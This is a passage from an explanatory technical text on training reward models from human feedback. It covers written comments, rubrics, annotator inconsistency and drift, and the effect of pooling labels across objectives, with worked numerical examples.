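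Each f is the share of the remark that concerns one kind of object, and each w is the value that the teacher places on it. The learner first estimates every w as 0, with a variance of 25, and assumes a noise variance of 0.5. The remark about light-blue squares has a sentiment of +13, so the estimate for them moves to 13 × 25/25.5, or about 12.7. "Keep it up excellent" has a sentiment of +17. If the robot had just collected equal numbers of two kinds of object, the estimates for both would rise to about 16.3, because the remark doesn't show which of them the teacher liked, but later remarks can separate the two estimates.

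This method records which objective each statement concerned, unlike the simple total. It also splits messages at punctuation marks, so it would separate the painkiller comment into its three statements. The learner could then infer that the annotator likes clarity and dislikes length and wrong doses.

Sumers and colleagues tested two versions of the learner with new human teachers. The "literal" version used only what the teacher had written. The "pragmatic" version also treated remarks that named something without any sentiment, such as "pink circles", as praise, and lowered its estimates for everything the teacher had not mentioned. The literal version reached 34.7% of the highest possible score. The pragmatic version reached 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. The experiment doesn't show how much each addition contributed.

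Both assumptions suit a game in which the teacher points out what to collect, but they could fail badly on comments about answers. If the sentiment program rated "too long" as neutral, the learner would record the complaint as praise for length. The method also depended on a short list of shapes and colours and on word lists for recognising them, but nobody has a complete list of what an annotator might say about an answer.

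### Using the comment to revise something

A developer can use a comment as an instruction for revision instead of scoring it. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the comment guides revisions to the reward function, which GPT-4 writes as program code. The prompt contains the user's one-sentence goal for a simulated robot and a description of the objects and measurements the code can use. The system runs the code to catch errors and trains a policy on the resulting reward. The user then watches a video of the policy and comments on it, and GPT-4 rewrites the code with that comment in its prompt.

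A user asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, and it lay on its back. The user replied that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and GPT-4 revised the reward code. The policy trained on the new code lay the right way up. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started from an example of good reward code, and by less when it had started without one. But Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves and tested them on only these two tasks. Even before comments, GPT-4's reward code did about as well as experts' code on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

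A person can read reward code and check whether the comment changed anything. Such code works for robots because a program can measure positions and angles. For the painkiller answer, a program could count the words and look up the dose, but it would have no formula for clarity.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used written comments to revise the output instead of the reward. An annotator read a language model's summary of a Reddit post and described its most important shortcoming. The model wrote five revisions based on the comment and estimated how likely each was to have incorporated it. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate the revision with the highest estimate. The estimates only helped to choose among revisions. If the same method worked as intended on the painkiller answer, the training example would keep the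 clear explanation and correct the dose.

After training on 5,000 examples, the comment-trained model wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained to imitate the human-written summaries and 27.3% for one trained on unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. A reward model fitted to ordinary comparisons did better than all three when it picked the best of 64 summaries from an existing model. Combining the two approaches gave the best result, with evaluators preferring the summaries to human-written ones 50.8% of the time when the reward model picked from 64 summaries by the comment-trained model.

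The comments explain only part of the improvement. Evaluators preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a comment, 63.9% when it had a comment, and 69.1% when it also chose the best of five revisions. Even these chosen revisions fixed the main fault described in the comment only 57.4% of the time, so many of the training examples probably still contained that fault. Newer models are likely to revise more reliably. In a test of removing specified words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%.

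### Do written reasons improve a reward model?

If comments contain more information than choices, a reward model trained on both should predict people's preferences better than one trained on choices alone. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested this at Nvidia in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators saw each prompt with two responses. They rated each response on the five attributes of the original HelpSteer, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both responses but not declare a tie. Finally, they explained their choice in their own words, in about four sentences on average.

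The guidelines ranked following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, but set few rules for the annotators' explanations. As a result, 7.6% of the explanations didn't identify the better response. The team discarded these and rewrote the rest to give the reasons first and end with a standard sentence naming the better response. It then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to generate the reasons and the verdict from a prompt and two responses. Other versions of Llama were trained on the annotators' choices as Bradley-Terry models or on the helpfulness ratings by regression. The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known, and on two of its four categories.

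| Reward model | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, strong preferences count more | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry with strengths | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
| Generates only the verdict | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Generates reasons, then the verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |

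The models that learned from written reasons did worse than the Bradley-Terry and regression models. Part of the gap comes from the format, since comparing two responses in text is a different task from scoring each one separately. The last two rows are a fairer test of the reasons because both models generate text. There, the reasons lowered the overall score by 1.9 points but raised the score by 2.2 points on Chat-Hard, which tests the choice between good and very good answers and most resembles the training data. The largest loss was in mathematics and coding, probably because an explanation of why one itinerary is better than another can teach a model little about either subject.

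Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out for itself why one response is better, perhaps more effectively than by imitating people's explanations. They note that their roughly 6,600 explanations were few and unstructured, so a larger or more structured set might give a different result. Explanations still help a person check a verdict, but generating one can take hundreds of tokens (word fragments), while a scoring model needs only about as much computation as generating a single token.

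### Grading against written criteria

A *rubric* provides structure. Someone lists in advance what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain, and a language model checks each answer against the list. DeepMind's rules for Sparrow worked similarly, but the same rules applied to every conversation.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists to train a small language model on medical and scientific questions. Other language models wrote the rubrics, usually working from a reference answer, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because a rapid correction is dangerous. The right-hand column shows the weights that the team gave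 to each category in training:

| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
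| Avoids neglecting the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

Under *explicit aggregation*, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, which is 5.3 here. An answer that meets every criterion except recommending a dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that recommends the right dose but omits the calculation and the patient's values scores 3.9/5.3, or 0.74, though a doctor would probably prefer it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this problem compensation, because an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

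Under *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gives the answer one overall score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with both methods, and the overall score generally produced the best results. They describe fixed weights as easier to control and interpret but potentially brittle. Models trained on the overall score beat those trained on a judge's score without any rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o mini judged answers in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, which may have inflated the HealthBench gain but doesn't affect the science test.

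The comparison doesn't prove that weights are the problem with explicit aggregation, because the overall score also has ten levels where each criterion has two, and the judge can consider qualities that the rubric omits. In a separate experiment, removing the category labels from the rubrics changed the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the stated importance of the criteria seems to have mattered little. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) similarly found that judging accuracy depended more on how well the criteria were designed than on how they were weighted. With one judge model, a plain list with importance scores was the most accurate method tested, and with another, a more elaborate weighting scheme added only 0.27 percentage points.

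Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score based on how much more probable "Yes" is than "No". They define a criterion's *reward gain* as the average score of answers that really meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. Suppose the judge gives more confident verdicts on length than on doses, so that brevity has a gain of 20 and correctness a gain of 4. With equal weights, brevity has five times as much influence on the total as correctness.

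Fan and colleagues tried the obvious correction, using the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, but it made the judge's rankings worse. The share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling magnifies errors as well as differences. If the judge's scores for doses vary at random by 4 points, dividing them by 4 makes the random variation as large as the whole gap between a right and a wrong dose. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers produced better rankings. Replacing the continuous scores with yes-or-no verdicts lowered the share on the first dataset from 75.3% to 31.4%, because it produced many ties, which counted as errors. The study defined the correct ranking as the one that puts the answer meeting more criteria first, so these results don't show which ranking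 people would prefer.

Adding up item scores also assumes that each item can earn credit independently. In the bicarbonate rubric, an explanation of why the first correction is partial deserves little credit if the answer then recommends the full 780 units. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) therefore represents the criteria as a dependency graph and adjusts each item's score based on the others before adding them.

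An overall score leaves these calculations to the judge, but like a person's overall verdict, it doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

### What annotators leave unsaid

"Clear, but too long, and the dose is wrong" contains nothing about whether the answer warned people with liver disease. The annotator may have seen a good warning and had no complaint, which would add a point for safety and bring the unweighted total to 0. She may think that a warning is unimportant here, in which case the total stays at −1. Or she may have forgotten to check, and then the total could be 0 or −2, depending on what the answer contains. The methods above resolve this in different ways:

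| Method | What happens to an unmentioned objective | Implied reading |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a description | The game's own reward still covers it | The description need not be complete |
| Literal sentiment regression | Its estimated value stays the same | None |
| Pragmatic sentiment regression | Its estimated value falls | Unimportant or unwanted |
| Revising reward code | It may stay out of the code until a user asks for it | Forgotten |
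| Revising the output | A standing instruction can still ask for it | Not the worst fault |
| Rubric with a weighted sum | It has no effect on the reward | Unimportant |
| Rubric with an overall score | The judge decides | None |

The pragmatic learner's interpretation is the riskiest for judging answers. If a comment mentioned only the dose, the learner would lower its estimates of the value of clarity and safety warnings, and after enough such comments it might start to avoid both. Annotators often mention only what is wrong, so the learner would most undervalue the qualities they take for granted.

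Xie and colleagues expect users to forget to mention some requirements. Someone who tells a robot to open a cabinet may not think to add that it should pull the handle rather than the edge of the door. Pulling the edge could damage both the robot and the furniture. Showing the user a video of the robot gives her a chance to notice the omission, but only if it has visible consequences. Most readers would see nothing wrong, for example, with an assistant's answer that left out a warning about liver disease.

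Scheurer and colleagues asked annotators for only the most important shortcoming, so a comment that doesn't mention length shows at most that length was not the worst problem. In the team's earlier paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the developers chose the objectives that annotators did not mention. They wrote these into the prompt for revisions, which always called for a summary that is coherent, accurate, concise and detailed, and above all incorporates the feedback.

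With a rubric, the omission happens earlier, when somebody writes the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that such omissions lowered performance. Models trained on rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0% on HealthBench, compared with 35.9% when the rubrics were written with one. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Using one generic list for every prompt also did worse than writing a rubric for each prompt, because the generic list missed what particular questions required.

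A team can learn what silence about an objective means by asking annotators to judge that objective directly. HelpSteer2's annotators rated correctness and verbosity before they wrote their explanations, and by a language model's count, 61% of the explanations discussed correctness and 24% discussed verbosity. Comparing the ratings with the explanations would show how often annotators left out a difference they had noticed. Where no ratings exist, a team could take a random sample of comments that don't mention safety and ask the annotators whether the answers were safe. If 90 out of 100 found the answer safe and 10 found a fault, silence about safety would get an average score of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. The team would still need to check high-risk topics directly, because a high average doesn't protect people who read one of the ten faulty answers.

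## How annotators adapt their judgements

Asking an annotator about every objective directly still doesn't guarantee a stable judgement. Suppose she reads a model's 200-word answer about painkillers. She may praise it as concise because the model used to write 600 words. She may mark it down because she wants the model to aim for 100 words, even though she would be happy to receive the answer herself. She may accept it if asked whether it is helpful but reject it if asked whether it serves the user well. She may also have had no opinion about its length until the form asked for one.

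An annotator may adapt to the learner's current behaviour, teach the learner deliberately, follow the wording of the question, or form a preference only when asked. These four cases need different remedies, even though the label looks the same in each.

### Judging against what the learner did before

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) hired online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that included treats, scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers told each trainer beforehand that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted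 route.

Each dog made three trips. On the first two it behaved as the researchers had described, but on the third every dog took the detour, so all the trainers saw the same first step. On average, trainers gave that step 9.8 points if they had a bad dog, −18.3 if they had an alright dog and −10.8 if they had a good dog. The last two averages did not differ significantly, so the experiment shows that people reward improvement but doesn't show that they make fine distinctions in how much a dog has improved. It also doesn't separate the effect of what trainers saw the dog do from the effect of what the researchers had told them about it.

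The dog's task had two objectives, speed and keeping off the green squares. The detour was slower in both comparisons, but only a bad dog benefited from it. A trainer's feedback therefore depended on which objective the dog was currently failing.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

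advantage = value of the action − average value of the current behaviour

Suppose three actions are worth 2, 6 and 10 points. The middle action has an advantage of +4 while the learner nearly always takes the worst one, but −4 once it has learned to take the best one. Praise for the best action also fades as that action becomes routine. An algorithm that treats praise as a fixed reward can then lower its estimate of the action's value and unlearn the good behaviour. The team's algorithm, COACH, avoids this problem by treating the feedback as an advantage.

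The same effect could distort ratings of a chat assistant collected over several rounds of training. A 200-word answer might earn 4 for brevity in the first round and 2 in the third, after the model has learned to write shorter ones. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because the annotator judges two answers to the same prompt against the same baseline, which cancels when the reward model takes the difference between their scores. But if months of reading long answers have made her care more about brevity, her choice between a short answer and a thorough one will also change. A team can check for this change by including some first-round pairs in every later round.

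### Expecting the learner to fail

Annotators also form expectations about what the learner will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with two routes to its destination, a short one along a cliff and a long, safe one. A clip of a car driving perfectly along the cliff looks better to an annotator who expects the trained car to drive that well. If the trained car drives less accurately, her preference may lead it to take the cliff route and go over the edge.

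In a simpler version, a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one leads to a second choice that either wins or loses. If the learner will make the losing choice more than half the time, the annotator should prefer the safe action, even though a perfect learner should take the risk. Dandekar and colleagues propose a preference model based on how capable the annotator believes the learner is, instead of assuming perfect play. In their simulations, assuming a perfect learner often led to worse results, and the best results typically came from beliefs close to what the learner could achieve after training. In their human study, priming people about the agent's capabilities significantly changed their preferences.

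This makes it harder to infer how someone weighs speed against safety. She may choose the long road because she cares a lot about safety, or because she thinks the car drives badly. Similarly, an annotator might prefer an assistant to withhold a correct dose because she expects it to get the next one wrong. Telling annotators what the system can do would reduce the first problem, and telling them to judge only the answers on the screen might reduce the second.

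### Teaching on purpose

People in the dog experiment had the job of training something, whereas Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people choose differently merely because they know an AI will learn from their choices. Their participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Someone who cares only about money should accept even $1, but people often turn down offers they find unfair.

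In the first experiment, the researchers analysed data from 213 people, who each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. They told 110 of these people that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and reminded them with a picture of a webcam. This group rejected significantly more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did. The two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike, and whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

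The participants could have been acting out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would offer them more money at the next session. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told some participants that only other people would meet the AI they trained. These participants also gave up money to make the AI fairer.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same change across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some participants later played again after learning that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often.

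People thus gave fairness more weight relative to money when they thought they were teaching. Labels that show how people think an AI should behave are useful for setting its rules, but they may not predict which answer the same people would choose for themselves. Paid annotators usually know that they are training a model, so a team can't easily avoid the effect. For a sample of pairs, it can ask both "Which answer would you rather receive?" and "Which answer should the assistant learn to give?" If the choices differ, the team has to decide which question its reward should follow. Given the habit that Treiman and colleagues observed, it may be better to put the two questions to different people, because someone who has spent weeks teaching may keep answering as a teacher after the question changes.

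### Changing the question, or the annotator

Algorithms that learn from human feedback assume a rule for how people choose, but people may follow a different one. Researchers usually respond by looking for a more accurate rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead encouraged people to follow the rule the algorithm assumes.

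Their participants compared clips of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose it starts eight moves from the goal, and each clip shows three moves. In clip A it collects a coin but ends seven moves from the goal. In clip B it drives straight towards the goal and ends five moves away.

| | Points in the clip | Points by the end of the best remaining route |
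|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −3 + 1 = −2 | −2 − 7 + 50 = 41 |
| Clip B | −3 | −3 − 5 + 50 = 42 |

The *partial return* rule adds up the points within each clip and favours A. The *regret* rule measures how far the moves fall short of the best possible play and favours B. Most algorithms assume partial return. If an annotator who thinks in terms of regret chooses B, such an algorithm will infer that the coin has negative value, because the coin is the only difference in points between the clips. The reward model can therefore learn the wrong value for one of the objectives even when the annotator chooses honestly.

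The researchers tried three ways to change how people chose:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Show the partial return or regret of each clip | People followed either rule closely |
| Train people to use one of the rules | People followed either rule closely |
| Change only the question | People moved towards either rule, but the change was significant only for particular rules in particular settings |

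The first intervention is only a proof of concept, because researchers must already know the reward function to use it. Training annotators doesn't require this knowledge, but its effects transferred poorly. In a follow-up experiment, people learned a rule in one domain and had to apply it in another, and for one of the rules the training had no effect in the new domain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the task was too tiring. An annotator trained to balance accuracy and brevity in medical answers may also need new training before she judges computer code.

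Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences, not what they value. This is plausible in a game whose rules set the value of a coin. But no rules set the value of brevity in an answer about painkillers, so training annotators to give it half the weight of accuracy would put the trainer's values into the labels. That is acceptable when annotators are there to apply a company's policy, but not when the company wants to learn the public's opinion. Their tasks are also sequential, whereas most chatbot training uses judgements of single replies, for which the two rules usually lead to the same choice.

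### Preferences that form when someone asks

In all of these experiments, people had something definite to react to. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no settled preference before they see the question. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* rests on real considerations, but the person forms it on the spot from whichever ones come to mind.

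Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, and found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same model's identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could imagine no preference that would explain it. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a reply that declined to say whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, and attributed four to careless reading or confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

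The counts depend on the researchers' judgement of what a person could plausibly care about. They also cover only cases chosen because they were inconsistent, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person rated a request to override a reactor's boron controls at 100 and a similar, reworded request at 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Some of that difference may be a reasonable response to the wording, since only one of the reactor prompts asks to increase reactivity rapidly, and people rated it 15 points more harmful on average.

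#### Is it only a weak preference?

The standard Bradley-Terry model treats wavering between two answers as a weak preference. If someone chooses answer A over B on 75% of occasions, the model gives A a reward 1.1 higher than B's. Ghafouri and colleagues think training on that difference is reasonable when the person weighs real considerations differently on each occasion, but not when she has no preference or when her choice depends on something the reward model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers.

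For example, suppose one annotator chooses A 75% of the time regardless of position, and another chooses it 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. If each order is equally common, both choose A 75% of the time, so the formula gives the same result for both. Showing them the pair again can reveal the difference. If repeated choices are independent, the first annotator agrees with herself 62.5% of the time whether or not the order changes, while the second agrees with herself 67% of the time when the order stays the same and 58% when it changes.

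Random ordering would keep this bias out of the reward, but a team can't randomise the content of an answer. If medical vocabulary makes an answer feel safer to annotators, the reward model will learn to favour that vocabulary.

The objection has more force for non-attitudes. Someone with no preference between two greetings will choose each about half the time, and the formula will correctly give no lead. But her labels do harm when they are mixed with other people's. If 90% of annotators with a real opinion prefer A, the lead is 2.2, but if a fifth of the annotators choose at random, it falls to 1.5. People may have firm opinions about accuracy and hardly any about tone. Random labels would then shrink the leads for tone more than those for accuracy, which would change the balance between the two objectives though nobody decided to change it.

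#### What happens when a team removes inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured each PluriHarms annotator's inconsistency within themes such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variance of her ratings on a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of her ratings. A ratio near 1 means her ratings within the theme vary about as much as her ratings in general.

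They then simulated majority votes by five annotators on whether each prompt was harmful. Filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. On a scale of 0 to 100, the more consistent half rated prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the other half did. This is the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents it as the effect of filtering. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, filtering would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

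The 18.6% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In an appendix, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Removing half the annotators at random would therefore probably change some labels too.

A high ratio does not prove that an annotator contradicted herself, because the prompts within a theme are different. Someone who rates five privacy prompts at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 may be distinguishing carefully between them, yet she would look less consistent than someone who rates all five at 90. The measure may also make strict annotators look more consistent, because they give so many prompts the maximum that their ratings can't vary much. That could explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

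Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who combines several objectives, because filtering the harm labels in this way but not the helpfulness labels will make the reward stricter about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that age, politics and the other traits they examined barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so screening recruits for those traits won't solve the problem.

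#### Does weighing more objectives make people less consistent?

The reply about Kanye West suggests that people are more likely to waver when objectives conflict. The difference between the two datasets also hints at this. The typical PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56.4% of the similar items they rated, against 36.7% for the typical PluriHarms annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that scoring a whole conversation involves more considerations than rating the harm in one prompt.

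This is weak evidence because the datasets also differ in content, annotators and how similar the paired items had to be. A proper test would have all annotators judge the same answers, randomly assign each person to consider one, two or three objectives, and repeat some items to measure consistency. If consistency fell as the number of objectives rose, that would be a reason to ask for separate judgements, regardless of what those judgements reveal.

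### Different standards, and standards that move together

Annotators can also be consistent in their own judgements and still disagree with each other about what the question means. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) re-examined 160 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Three new annotators judged each pair and explained their reasoning. They could also answer that both replies were good or both were bad, which the original task did not allow.

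Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% of the disagreements among the three to different thresholds, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to questions with highly subjective answers. Two annotators have different criteria if one thinks a helpful answer about painkillers must state the dose and the other thinks it must first ask about the user's health. They have different thresholds if both want a safety warning, but one accepts "read the leaflet" and the other expects the warning to mention liver disease.

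Plain mistakes explained only 2% of these cases, but 64% of a different group, in which the original label contradicted both the new majority and all eight reward models that Yeh and colleagues used as a check. Correcting careless labels would therefore do little to help with the pairs on which people disagree. The sample is small. The team also deliberately gave annotators no strict definitions, as in the original project, so better instructions might have prevented some of the disagreement.

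Annotators' standards can also drift as they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful conditions may change what annotators reward. Someone who has spent weeks reading distressing material might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If many annotators shared this shift, collecting more labels would not remove it. Suppose rested annotators choose the comforting answer 50% of the time and strained ones 70%. If each group supplies half the labels, the comforting answer is chosen 60% of the time and leads by 0.41 in log-odds, whether there are a thousand labels or a million. A check on agreement could miss the shift because the annotators might still agree well with one another.

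This remains a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test it but have not measured the effect. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate content or label it for safety. There is less evidence about people who compare a chatbot's replies.

### Checking whether judgements are stable

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding checks to ordinary annotation work. The table combines three of these checks with a fourth, which tests what happens when objectives conflict.

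| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item later | Random answers, unsettled views and drift | A steady but unintended meaning of "helpful" |
| Swap the order of two answers | Choosing by position | Bias towards features of the answers |
| Reword the criterion | Sensitivity to the wording | A misunderstanding that survives both wordings |
| Include conflict pairs with an agreed answer | Priorities or meanings that differ from the instructions | Disagreement about cases that nobody has settled |

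For the first check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. Each annotator should see at least 15 to 20 repeats. That is enough to find people who answer at random, since someone guessing between two answers would match their earlier choice on 15 or more of 20 repeats only about 2% of the time. It is too few for finer distinctions, since a person who is 80% consistent could easily score 70% or 90%. The check is cheap, since adding 500 repeats to 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each costs $250.

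The direction of the changes can reveal drift. Suppose an annotator preferred the shorter answer on 8 of 20 pairs in her first week and on 14 of the same 20 a month later. If seven choices moved towards the shorter answer and one moved away, her standard has probably shifted. If four had moved each way, leaving the total at 8, the changes would look more like indecision. If several colleagues moved in the same direction, the team should look for a common cause, such as a new instruction, a run of very long answers or a change in working conditions.

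The second check works best alongside the first. A team should show some repeated pairs in the same order and others reversed, because people sometimes change their minds even when nothing on the screen has changed. The results suggest an order effect only if annotators change their answers more often on the reversed pairs.

Rewording a question can change the objectives it covers. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. But asking whether a response is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds an objective, so a different answer would not indicate inconsistency.

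None of these three checks will detect an annotator who consistently applies a different meaning of "helpful". Suppose the team wants "helpful" to mean informative, but one annotator takes it to mean emotionally supportive. She may choose the same reassuring answer every time, in either order and under either wording, and so pass all three checks. To detect the misunderstanding, the team needs pairs of answers on which the two meanings lead to different choices, such as a blunt answer that gives the correct dose and a kind one that omits it. If she always chooses the kind one, that is evidence that she has misunderstood the term.

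A team can use conflict pairs in the same way to test whether annotators switch priorities when the rule requires it. For example, OpenAI's evaluation rule was stricter about medical questions than about wine stains, so a team using that rule could include several pairs of each kind. The team should agree on the answers before it collects any labels, and it should use this check only where it is entitled to set the answer.

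Interviews help explain why annotators fail a check. For the most demanding projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking 10 to 20 annotators how they understand the criteria, and testing statistically whether some groups respond to particular items differently from others. An annotator who fails a conflict pair alone may need more training, but if half the team fails it in the same way, the instructions probably need rewriting.

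## Training a reward model on several objectives

Once a team has labels it trusts, it must decide how many scores to learn from them. Suppose it has some comparisons labeled for helpfulness and others labeled for harmlessness. It can train one reward model on all of them to return a single score, train a separate model on each kind, or train one model that returns several scores. In the last design, a shared language model has a small output layer, called a *head*, for each objective.

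| Design | Labels it needs | Computation per answer | What sets the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled labels | Any comparisons, even without a record of the objective | One pass through one model | The mix of labels in the data |
| One model per objective | Labels that record the objective | One pass through every model | The rule for combining scores |
| One model, several heads | Usually ratings on each attribute | One pass through one model | The rule for combining scores, which may itself be learned |

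Pooling takes the least work and is often the only option, because many datasets record which answer raters preferred but not why. Separate models each learn from only part of the data, and a team with five objectives has to run five models on every answer. A single model with several heads avoids this, but it needs attribute ratings, which are harder to collect than comparisons.

### What a pooled score averages

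*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the objective she was asked about. HH-RLHF, the public release of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, has one part labelled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A model trained on both parts receives only the text and which response was preferred, so the objective behind each label is hidden context.

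Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1:

average value of A = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60

average value of B = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

B is far better on average, but 60% of annotators choose A. These comparisons don't record how strong each preference is, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. The result is the same if 60% of the labels are about helpfulness and favor A, while 40% are about harm and favor B. If the team had collected the two kinds of labels in the opposite proportions, B's reward would have been 0.41 higher than A's.

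Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. If the comparisons also include an answer C that everyone values at 0.5, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%. The reward model now scores B above A, although most annotators choose A over B. Adding an answer to the comparisons can therefore change how the reward model orders two other answers.

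Annotators can exploit this rule. If the 60% who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would return to first place.

The researchers give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model fitted to these users' comparisons makes it mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and harms poorer students a great deal. A model fitted to numerical ratings would recover each answer's average value across users and favour mentioning the grant. Comparisons can't in general recover that average, however many the team collects, but they do rank answers correctly if hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every answer.

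Averaging people's preferences isn't always better, because it would let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this could be dangerous. Averaging also assumes that everyone's preferences can be measured on a common scale, so that a point of harm to one person equals a point of help to another.

### Predicting a range of scores

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

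P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

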